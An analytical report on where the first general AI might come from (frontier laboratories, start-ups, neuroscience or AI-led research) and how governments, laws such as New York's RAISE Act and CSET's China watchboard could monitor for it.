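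This describes the diffusion paper almost perfectly and convolutional networks fairly well, but it doesn't fit the transformer. By 2017, many papers had already combined translation, attention and neural networks, so a measure of surprise would probably have ranked the most important AI paper of the decade as ordinary. Citations are also an imperfect guide to what helps people build a working system. A paper can be heavily cited because people find its argument interesting, while a change that saves 5% of training compute can be widely copied but rarely cited.

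The studies give good reason to expect outsiders to find ideas that insiders miss, especially on problems where insiders are stuck. But they measure success by prizes, publications or citations, so they give almost no reason to expect an outsider to build the first general AI.

### Failed imports

The table of origins includes only ideas that succeeded, ten in all, so it can make a field look like a rich source of breakthroughs even if most attempts to borrow from that field failed. Suppose AI researchers try 1,000 ideas from other sciences and 10 work, while they try 100 ideas of their own and 5 work. Two-thirds of the breakthroughs would have come from outside AI, but an investor choosing one idea to back should still prefer one from within AI, which would have a 5% chance of working, compared with 1% for an outside idea.

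No one knows how often attempts to bring ideas into AI from other fields fail, and it would be hard to find out. A doctoral student who spends a summer trying to adapt an equation from fluid dynamics, and gets worse results than the standard method, usually publishes nothing. Journal editors and historians also prefer successes.

A few ideas borrowed from other fields failed or disappointed but lasted long enough to leave records. In the 1990s computer scientists began to design "artificial immune systems", which imitate the way the body learns to tell its own cells from invaders. The idea was reasonable, since the immune system adapts to new threats and remembers them for years. The research led to conferences, textbooks and some useful programs for detecting intruders on computer networks, but no part of it is standard in today's leading models.

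Müller and Bostrom's list offers a slightly fairer test than the table of origins, because they wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. It names 14 approaches, not counting the options for other methods and for no method. Three of them, neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, became central to the leading systems. Swarm intelligence, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian nets and logic-based systems are useful but did not become central, and whole brain emulation is still a long way off. This success rate is much lower than the table's ten out of ten, and it is probably still too high, since an approach had to be fairly well known to get on the list.

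Even a successful idea can fall out of use. In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues published the Boltzmann machine, a neural network based on statistical physics. A simplified version helped to revive deep learning in 2006, when Hinton used it to prepare networks one layer at a time before ordinary training. A table of the origins of AI's main ideas made in 2008 would have featured it prominently. But AlexNet didn't use it in 2012, and by the time Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for inventing the Boltzmann machine, hardly any leading AI system used one.

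## Whether a new idea would stay with the field that found it

Absorption occurs when a better-funded group in another field adopts an idea and develops it. This would happen if neuroscientists found a new learning rule and a frontier laboratory used it to build general AI.

Much of the dispute over which field is most likely to produce the first general AI is about whether a large laboratory would adopt a new idea before the people who found it could build general AI themselves.

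### Alexander's argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't become general AI, and asks how new the necessary paradigm would have to be. He lists six landmarks in the development of today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He treats these as branching points in a family tree, and asks which is the last one that language models and general AI will share. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong at the transformer.

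As long as language models keep improving with scale, Alexander sees little reason for a laboratory to risk its money on anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" in which the laboratories try the alternatives they already know about until one works. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up. The laboratories wouldn't have to do that again, because they would already own the computers.

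AI laboratories probably won't wait for outsiders to find new ideas, and this makes them more likely to absorb the ones outsiders do find. The publication Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for large models that simulate the world, and that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. A laboratory that already has people working on alternatives can adopt an outsider's version faster.

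Alexander's point about computers is weaker. Spiking networks would gain much less from today's data centres, and a method that learns from robots would need recordings that no laboratory has. ChatGPT also needed more than scale, since his own list puts training on human feedback between the transformer and the chatbots.

### Where the dates come from

Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, the observation that the longer a technology or idea has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of two geysers, one that last erupted 10 minutes ago and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows only this should expect the first to erupt fairly soon and the second not to erupt in the next hour, because arriving at the very end of such a long wait would be a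 remarkable coincidence.

To turn this into a formula, let t₀ be the time since the last event. If the visitor arrives at a random moment between two eruptions, the fraction of the interval that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than t only if that fraction is below t₀/(t₀ + t), so

P(wait longer than t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that the first geyser stays quiet for another hour is 10/(10 + 60), or about 14%. The probability is one half when t = t₀, so the median wait equals the time already passed. It is three quarters when t = t₀/3, so the event has a 25% chance of happening by then.

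By 2026, the transformer had gone nine years without a successor of equal importance. A formula based on that elapsed time gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, which had gone sixteen years, the same chances apply to about five and sixteen years. Alexander concludes that people who consider language models a dead end should still allow a 25% chance that the replacement arrives within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect general AI. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years for a successor to the transformer, or 48 years for a successor to deep learning.

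The formula is older than Alexander's essay, and its best-known advocate is the physicist J. Richard Gott. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts the reasoning about random moments when the visitor hasn't read the sign. Once she knows how much time has passed, her forecast should depend on how long such intervals usually last. The formula is then correct only if half the paradigms that reach any given age last to at least twice that age, and nobody has shown that. Caves would use the formula only for things with no identifiable time scale.

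He gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, but treating all the major-league teams as equally good gave 26%. They won in 2005. One win is weak evidence for the second estimate, but that estimate is based on relevant knowledge that the first leaves out. In AI, such knowledge includes the enormous growth in the number of researchers since 2017. Alexander thinks this growth more than makes up for the fact that the easiest ideas have already been found, so he treats his dates as the latest one should expect.

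The law also has more than one version. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines it by the average remaining lifetime, which is proportional to the present age. Under Alexander's formula, the average wait is infinite because a few waits are extremely long. If the average wait were t₀ instead, the probability would be (t₀/(t₀ + t))², and the chance of a successor to the transformer would reach 50% in under four years.

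### Counting other events

Alexander's dates also depend on which landmarks he counts, and each rests on only one interval. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offer a formula that can use several past events:

P(no event within t) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

S is the number of events and T is the time since the earliest of them. With a single event this is the same as Alexander's formula. Applied to the landmarks on his list, with 1958 as the date for neural networks, it gives these waits from 2026:

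| Landmarks counted | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer only | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning only | 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks only | 23 years | 68 years |
| Several layers, deep learning and transformer | 6 years | 15 years |
| All six | 3 years | 8 years |

Alexander's choices fall in the middle, and using more of the history doesn't change them much. The choice of a single landmark matters far more. Someone who thinks general AI requires as big a change as the invention of neural networks gets a 25% chance of it only by about 2049.

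The formula may also be too optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary event so that the formula can be used with little or no data. They warn that it will do badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, which is roughly the situation nine years after the transformer. Without the imaginary event, the fifth row of the table becomes about 9 and 24 years.

Alexander starts from the assumption that the transformer is only a partial step toward general AI. The next paradigm might be another partial step, in which case general AI would require at least one more paradigm.

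### Byrnes's estimates

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes a future in which absorption probably wouldn't work. He thinks that language models lack the simple core of human intelligence, and he guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He expects the training to take less than a thousandth of the computation companies were using for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is about 2 × 10²².

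Training on one card might take many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, NVIDIA chips for data centres. Ten of them can do roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would finish in about 23 days at full speed. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could do this.

Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards general AI, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it far better than people at almost everything. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of research in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Byrnes thinks they will be two years apart at most, and that a single training run might even pass both points in the same week.

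If he's right, a frontier laboratory would lose both of its usual advantages. The new method wouldn't need huge data centres, and the laboratory would have very little time to notice the idea and copy it. Until shortly before it produced general AI, the method would look like a niche subject with good results on a few benchmarks and some enthusiastic supporters.

Byrnes bases his compute estimate on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, which he doesn't defend in that essay. He bases his labour estimate partly on a comparison with AlphaZero. Reaching human level is hard for a system that learns without imitating people, and he thinks whatever gets it there will also take it well beyond. He also expects some 100,000 neuroscience papers to supply the details once researchers understand the main principle.

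Readers made several objections in the comments below the essay. One argued that the first version to work would be inefficient and need a large cluster of computers. He said that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card, somebody with far more computing power would have a system that could do much of AI research. He estimated from AlphaZero's results that reaching strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching the level of a skilled human.

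Another reader pointed out that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine twenty innovations, and an AI with only some of them would be worth having. Byrnes replied that it would be worth having only if it could do something language models can't, and he doubts that it could until it had nearly all the innovations.

The objection about efficiency seems the stronger of the two. Better algorithms cut the compute that language models need by a factor of about three a year. If a brain-like method first worked with GPT-4's compute and then improved at the same rate, it would take more than six years to need only a thousandth of that compute, which would give large laboratories plenty of time to adopt it. But Byrnes argues in a later essay that this rate comes from features of language models that a brain-like system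 wouldn't share.

If Byrnes is right about the costs, a small group of outsiders could build the first general AI, but a frontier laboratory might still do it before them. He expects the crucial research to appear openly online, where people at the frontier laboratories can read it too, and a laboratory that took it seriously could assign hundreds of researchers to it.

### How AlexNet and the transformer changed hands

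When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, its three makers were at the University of Toronto. The Chinese company Baidu offered one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, $12 million for the rights to his work, but he wondered whether he could get more. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Hinton founded a company with his two students on a lawyer's advice and auctioned it. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Google won, as the university reported in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013).

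Anyone could already read the AlexNet paper, so Google was mainly buying people. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) quotes the offer that Google's Peter Norvig remembered making to Hinton, which a university could hardly match: "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, reportedly for more than $400 million. Yoshua Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. Facebook had hired LeCun in autumn 2013.

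Bengio stayed in Montreal, saying he didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier. Google researchers still made his laboratory's attention mechanism the basis of the transformer. So a company can take up an idea even if the people who had it won't work there.

The transformer's later history is less favourable to Alexander's view. Google invented it and had far more money and computers than OpenAI, but OpenAI scaled it up and turned it into a mass product, ChatGPT. *Transformer* attributes OpenAI's lead partly to Google's heavy commitment to reinforcement learning before 2017. Google's researchers then had to rush to catch up. A rich laboratory can evidently neglect even its own good idea for years because it prefers another.

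The transformer still ended up with an AI company that had access to a lot of computing power. Someone in 2017 could have correctly predicted that a well-funded AI laboratory would build the leading chatbot, but would have been wrong to name Google. The type of organisation that will build general AI is likewise easier to forecast than the particular one.

### Start-ups with a billion dollars

AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised about $1 billion, far more than Hinton's three-person company had. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 75 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. The companies also have to pay staff and run many failed experiments, but they could take a new method quite far before they needed a frontier laboratory's money.

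The startups working on new ideas aren't complete outsiders, since Yann LeCun and David Silver both came from large AI companies, and World Labs has already agreed to a sale. If one of the other startups found a method that clearly worked, it could probably raise enough money to stay independent, but its investors might prefer a quick sale.

### AI systems that find the next method

AI systems might find the next method, rather than outsiders or people at the frontier laboratories. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research told Transformer that a scaled-up language model might invent a way for AI to learn continually, even if the model couldn't do so itself. He doesn't expect that soon, because he thinks language models will have trouble going outside their own paradigm. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. Byrnes expects language models to help find the new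 method only in the way search engines and programming libraries do.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is one of the few measurements of how much AI research is led by AI. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is a company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

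The two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). Automation would have to remove at least half of the work to double the pace. So the lack of a doubling is weak evidence against automated research, and the 26% doesn't mean that Claude is finding new paradigms.

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's basic recipe isn't enough for general AI, and say that researchers are "frantically working" on what is missing. All fourteen list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so their employer is part of the competition they describe. They count continual learning and much longer memory as evolutions of the current paradigm, because large groups are already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely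 new architecture or training procedure. By that standard, the frontier laboratories could fill several of the gaps that critics point to without a paradigm shift.

AI systems might improve AI by writing better code and designs for their successors, producing better training data, or working in groups whose members specialise. AlphaZero improved by producing its own data while its design stayed the same. A new paradigm would have to come from better designs, so a laboratory could automate much of its research on data without getting closer to one.

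New learning methods may also be harder for an AI to find than mathematical proofs. A proof checker can confirm a correct proof immediately, but a new method often performs worse than the old one at first. Attention scored below an older translation program in 2014, and diffusion models took five years to become competitive. An AI doing this research would have discarded both if it kept only changes that immediately improved results.

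If an AI finds the next method, a frontier laboratory will probably have it first, because these laboratories can use their strongest models before anyone else and have the money to test thousands of suggestions. An outsider could still find it first with a model that a laboratory sells to the public.

### Observations that would favour each side

Frontier laboratories will look more likely to absorb a new idea if one of them takes a learning method from a university or start-up and trains a leading model with it within about a year. A plateau in language models would be a more demanding test. Alexander expects the laboratories to recover from one within months, so his argument would be seriously weakened if they spent two or three years trying the known alternatives without success.

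Byrnes's view is harder to test in advance, because he expects the decisive system to look unimpressive until it is almost finished. An early sign that he is right could be a small group turning a theory of the cortex into a program that learns language or a practical skill from little data, on a few ordinary chips and without imitating human text. If a brain-like method first worked on a huge cluster and took years to run on much less hardware, that would be strong evidence against his estimates.

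Evidence that an AI made a discovery would have to show that the idea came from the AI. A laboratory could publish the full record of a project in which a model proposed a new training procedure, and other groups could check that the procedure still beats the standard one as models get larger. A larger share of research "led" by AI would not be enough, because most research at a frontier laboratory improves its existing method.

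## Who should watch which fields

A government that wants early warning of general AI has to decide which experts to employ. Someone who is good at testing language models may not be able to tell an important neuroscience paper from an ordinary one, and a neuroscientist has no way to find out what a frontier laboratory trained last month. Most of the best-known efforts to track AI progress focus on language models. This makes sense if language models become general AI first, but it could miss early progress toward general AI from other approaches.

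### Inside the frontier laboratories

If a frontier laboratory builds the first general AI, its staff will probably use the system before anyone outside hears of it. The most useful watchers would then be evaluators who can test unreleased models and regulators who can demand information about them.

Sarma and colleagues list organisations that already do part of this work, including METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND itself. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also evaluate models. Other organisations track compute and investment, which the RAND review rates as two of the most robust signals. It gives scaling laws only a medium rating because a new architecture or training method could invalidate them. Someone who tracks chips and electricity can notice a huge training run, but usually can't tell whether the laboratory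 has changed its method.

Evaluators have a different problem, because tests become less reliable once models or their developers have seen the questions. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in the MMLU exam 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them found out only on the day OpenAI announced a result. Sarma and colleagues therefore want independent organisations to keep some questions secret and replace others as often as monthly. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if general AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

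Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI systems the most relevant indicator of a sudden jump. Only the laboratories can measure this well, and each has commercial reasons not to disclose it. They suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Anthropic's figure of 26% for work that Claude "leads" is about halfway to the first threshold, but a company's AI could "lead" work without substantially automating it, or the reverse.

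The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants thought the US government lacked the capacity to respond to more general AI. Options from the meeting include government testing of advanced models, a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, and regular information exchanges with frontier developers. The suggested warning signs, such as the ability to automate research or work alone for long periods, would apply to a system from any field. But a government that exchanges information only with frontier developers would learn late about a system built by anyone else.

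### What the law makes companies report

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, anyone who trains such a model and has the necessary connection to New York must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also register, publish a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

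Those summaries could reveal a powerful system before its release. Companies will file them every quarter with a new state office called DIGIT, according to WRFALP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also set up a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI independently.

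However, the summaries are about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the definition as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons, certain crimes without human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. A system that could do any office job safely would be general AI, but its developer might have little to report.

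California already uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2027 also has a $500 million revenue test and adds independent audits. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the European Commission designate smaller models too.

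These thresholds are high compared with many of the systems in the earlier sections:

| System | Training operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above New York's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters | About 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| ESM3, the protein model | About 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Brain-like AI, by Byrnes's estimate | About 2 × 10²² | No | No |

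V-JEPA 2, Meta's robot-planning model, isn't close to 10²⁶ training operations either. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with a billion parameters would need more than a thousand times as many tokens as Llama 3 was trained on to reach that level.

Legislators had good reasons to set a high threshold. A lower one would cover hundreds of ordinary projects, and small groups can't afford a compliance department. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final amendment, concluded that start-ups would probably fall outside the law. It also said the earlier version covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final definition, as Mondaq summarises it, depends on the number of computing operations. New York also exempts qualifying research at its accredited colleges and universities.

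### Start-ups that work on vision, robots and reinforcement learning

The best-funded start-ups can afford to cross New York's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At the price quoted in the previous section, $1 billion buys about 15 times that much compute. But AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have little or no revenue, so they would have only the basic duties in New York. World Labs may have additional duties if its sale to AMD goes through, because the revenue test counts affiliates.

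The legal definitions could also exclude a new kind of system. In New York, a foundation model must be trained on "a broad data set", produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. David Silver wants AI to learn from its own practice without human examples, and lawyers could dispute whether that practice is a data set. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or pictures or video from text. A pure JEPA like LeCun's generates none of these because it predicts codes. The guidelines call the test indicative, so officials who knew about a JEPA could still classify it as general-purpose.

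Specialists who know how to read their field's own tests are best placed to notice progress toward general AI. If a headline claimed that a robot can pick up and place objects it has never seen, a roboticist would ask how many attempts the researchers made, whether they moved the camera until it worked, and who broke the task into steps. The answers for V-JEPA 2 make it look much further from general AI than such a headline would.

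Robotics seems to lack a widely accepted equivalent of METR's time horizon. One candidate is the number of hours a robot must practice before it can do an unfamiliar chore in a stranger's kitchen. People outside the field would immediately understand a drop from 500 hours to 5 in two years. An independent group would have to choose the kitchens, since a company could easily train its robots on the ones in its own building.

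Start-ups can also keep their best results secret for commercial reasons. Investors see some of these results, but they sign confidentiality agreements and have a financial interest in good news. Outsiders would have to rely on papers, product demonstrations, job advertisements and former employees, and would probably learn of a breakthrough months late. A government could shorten the delay by offering free, confidential testing to companies below the legal thresholds. Some might accept, because a good result from a government laboratory would help them raise money.

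### Specialists in a science

Specialists in protein structure prediction are the obvious people to watch that field, but they focus on whether a method predicts proteins. At the end of each CASP contest, the judges could also ask which parts of the winning program would work on data unrelated to molecules. An AI researcher could then try those parts on text or robot recordings.

This exercise would have been fairly reassuring about AlphaFold 2, since its new parts suit only objects in space. It would take perhaps a few weeks of work every two years, so it would be worth doing even if general AI is very unlikely to come from biology.

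Governments watch biological models mainly because someone could use one to make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ESM3's training used about ten times the reporting threshold, so the order might have brought a promising general method to the government's attention. But officials would have asked about security and dangerous uses, not about whether the learning method could someday do other work, such as accounting.

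Biologists' own precautions have the same purpose. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data to make harmful uses harder. This is sensible, but it doesn't test whether the learning method is general. That would require retraining the model on unrelated data, which biosecurity experts have no reason to do.

Mathematics needs less separate monitoring because the frontier laboratories now produce the most striking results in it. Mathematicians are still needed to judge whether a proof contains a new idea or cleverly combines old ones.

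### CSET's watchboard for China

A neuroscience breakthrough could come from any country with good brain research, and the researchers would probably publish it. Watching for one therefore mostly means reading published research in several languages. CSET has the most detailed plan for doing this, which covers Chinese work on brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and mainstream machine learning.

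Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China’s Advanced AI Research*, describe a pilot version of what they call a watchboard. It works roughly like this:

1. Analysts compile a starting list of institutions and scientists from Chinese websites, conference programmes and academic papers.
2. They put the list in a database that also records links, such as who writes papers with whom.
3. They choose 100 to 200 search terms in Chinese and English, including scientists' names and phrases such as "continual learning" and "concept formation".
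4. Programs regularly search for those terms in the database, in large collections of papers, on the web and in the news.
5. People who read Chinese check the results and decide what deserves a warning.

The analysts also keep lists of indicators to watch for, such as larger budgets, the recruitment of foreign specialists, a burst of articles that define "intelligence", and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. They admit that nobody knows which indicators matter, because general AI has no precedent.

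The CSET analysts give one success and one failure from their early work. The success concerns Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis ran an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011. A 2017 survey of general AI projects worldwide dropped it from the list. When the analysts searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute with an unusual number of permanent posts, a professor who called solving catastrophic forgetting the key to general AI, and 93 papers co-written with the technology company Tencent.

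This is weaker than it sounds. The analysts didn't find a very active general AI programme at Xiamen, and they acknowledge that the joint papers show only that people work together. Two groups could write 93 papers together about recognising faces or recommending videos. The searches did show that analysts can find a group again after other observers have stopped following it.

Analysts missed several early clues in Wuhan, where two of China's main state-backed groups later set up general AI projects. Wuhan University's School of Information Management published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other institution on CSET's list, and was second in 2020. Two scientists at another university in the city received grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million for mapping and imaging the brain, when the average for comparable projects was under $120,000. The analysts left both grants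 out of their totals because they were so unusual.

A warning system should send extreme values to a human reader, even though leaving them out makes sense when calculating a typical figure. A reader might have noticed that both grants went to the same city. Even then, it would have been hard to conclude much, because the money was for brain imaging and the computing centre that made Wuhan important for AI didn't open until May 2021.

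Hannas and colleagues said in 2022 that no liberal democracy had a system, inside or outside its intelligence agencies, for collecting and analysing foreign science from open sources in this way. They said China had run one aimed at American technology for six decades, with about 100,000 staff. They asked for a team of about eleven people, six of them linguists. In May 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers with a strong language model, Hannas and colleagues repeated that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking AI progress in China.

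Outsiders can't fully check that claim, because intelligence agencies don't publish lists of what they monitor. Hannas was the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China, so he is better informed than most. He and his colleagues also have a stake in the claim, since they are asking for money for the kind of work they do. But their Wuhan example is persuasive because the failure was their own, even though they had followed Chinese AI for years.

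Another weakness of the method is that papers come mostly from universities. When Hannas and colleagues counted Chinese papers on embodied AI from 2022 to 2025, China Unicom was the only company among the 25 institutions with the most papers. Yet one Beijing district has 297 companies in the field. A breakthrough at one of these companies might never appear in a count of papers.

The same analysts call current knowledge of Chinese AI "fractional" because it depends on a few people who can read Chinese and on occasional visits. In December 2025 they called for a much larger effort, shared among allies, that would also test China's claims against work done elsewhere. Such tests would fill the biggest gap in the original plan, which could show who was working towards general AI but not how well they were doing.

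Good monitoring can also prevent panic. The 2022 proposal cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. A similar false belief that China was about to build general AI could start a race to build it first.

### If a few chips are enough

Byrnes is much more pessimistic about watching, because he thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a brain-like general AI once the method is known. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that governments knowing the location of every giant data centre and what code it was running would probably be better than not knowing, but "only marginally helpful". Ten data-centre chips fit in an ordinary server room, and their electricity use would not stand out in an office building.

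Before that point, he thinks governments are very unlikely to be able to regulate people who publish experiments with toy models, so he calls discussing it a waste of time. The evidence would be public, but one important toy model would be hard to recognise among thousands of others.

An official who searches papers for worrying keywords could mistake work on more powerful AI for safety research, a problem that CSET's plan doesn't address. Byrnes says that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in terms that sound like safety research, such as "robustness", "adaptability" or "interpretability". He also fears that campaigns against language models will help these researchers, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either.

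His argument against tracking data centres depends on his very low estimate of the compute a brain-like system would need. If the first such system is inefficient and needs a large cluster, as a commenter on his essay argued, people who track compute might detect it. Data-centre records would also be useful for following language models, which most forecasters consider the more likely route to general AI.

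A watcher who takes Byrnes seriously would hire a few people who understand both machine learning and the cortex. They would read new work, run the published code on harder problems, and report anything that keeps improving. They might find nothing for ten years, so the job would be hard to fund, and it would probably be hard to keep good people.

### Dividing a limited effort

No organisation can watch every field closely, so it has to decide how much attention each deserves. The following calculation is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the decisive advance has an 80% chance of appearing in the laboratories that scale language models, 15% in other machine learning, 4% in neuroscience and 1% in protein research. If the advance appears in a field where watchers have spent x units of effort, they detect it in time with probability

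1 − exp(−x/10)

Ten units give a 63% chance of detection, twenty give 86%, and thirty give 95%. Each additional unit helps less than the one before, because the early effort goes to the easiest sources. In a field with probability p, the gain from a little more effort is

(p/10) × exp(−x/10)

per unit. The best plan always spends the next unit where this gain is highest. Language-model laboratories start far ahead, with a gain of about 8 percentage points per unit, so all of the first 16.7 units go there. By then the gain has fallen to 1.5 points, the same as for the first unit in other machine learning. From that point on, the plan divides new effort equally between the two.

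With 30 units of effort, this gives 23.4 to the laboratories, 6.6 to other machine learning and nothing to the rest. One more unit would add about 0.8 points in either of the first two fields but only 0.4 in neuroscience, so it isn't worth moving a unit there. This follows the rule of equal marginal gains, which says that the last unit should add the same amount in every field that gets any effort, and that no other field should offer more.

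The overall chance of detection is then 79.5%. Putting all the effort into the laboratories would give 76.0%, and dividing it equally among the four fields would give 52.8%. Neuroscience would get its first unit only when the budget passed 43 units, and protein research only when it passed 85.

The best split changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Language-model laboratories | Other machine learning | Neuroscience | Protein research |
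|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 23.4 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Others already spend 20 units on the laboratories | 12.2 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Neuroscience is five times easier to watch | 22.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| A warning from neuroscience is worth five times as much | 20.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 0 |

The row that accounts for effort others already spend is probably closest to the real situation, since METR, Epoch AI and the government institutes mostly study frontier models. In that case, a new organisation should spend more than half its effort elsewhere, even though it still believes the laboratories have an 80% chance of being first. This assumes the existing evaluators share what they find. If they work under confidentiality agreements, a newcomer might have to repeat some of their tests.

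If progress is as sudden as Byrnes expects, an early warning from neuroscience might be worth much more than one from a field that moves slowly. But it would also be harder to get, because the system would look unimpressive until late. If a neuroscience warning were worth five times as much but was also five times as hard to get, the best split of attention would again give neuroscience nothing.

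The calculation also treats the fields as separate. If a frontier laboratory adopted an idea from neuroscience, people watching the laboratory would get a second chance to notice it. That's a reason to spend somewhat less on the smaller fields, unless the purpose is to have several years' warning. Nobody knows the probabilities to within a few points, so the difference between 2.3 units and zero shouldn't decide whether anyone reads neuroscience papers. Someone should probably spend a small amount on each field to find out whether the numbers are badly wrong.

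### Signs worth checking

Some signs would be worth investigating in any field. All of them also have ordinary explanations:

| Sign | Possible false alarm | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A system learns a new skill from far less data than its rivals | It learned something similar in earlier training | Count all its earlier data, and test it on a task invented afterwards |
| One system does several unrelated tasks | Its developers trained a separate copy for each | Test a single copy, with the same weights, on all of them |
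| A frontier laboratory hires or buys a group from another field | It wants a product or good engineers | See whether it gives the group a large share of its computers |
| A productive group stops publishing | It lost its funding | Find out where its members went |
| Scores jump on an old and respected test | The questions leaked, or the method suits only that test | Use unpublished questions and a different kind of data |

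AlphaZero would have failed the second check because it used a separate network for each game. AlphaFold 2 would have set off the alarm for a jump in test scores, and the follow-up would have shown that the method was superb but specific to proteins.

Hiring is a useful sign because a laboratory's managers may know about results that aren't public, and they are spending real money. Google's purchase of Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company was a good sign that neural networks were about to become important. AMD's agreement to buy World Labs is a weaker sign, because AMD wants help designing chips.

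False alarms would greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose watchers look at 1,000 promising results a year and one of them is a step to general AI. If a warning sign appears in 90% of real cases and 5% of the others, about 51 results will trigger it, and each has less than a 2% chance of being real. If an expert needs two weeks to check each result, checking them all would keep two experts busy for a year. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave three or four results, each with about a 24% chance of being real.

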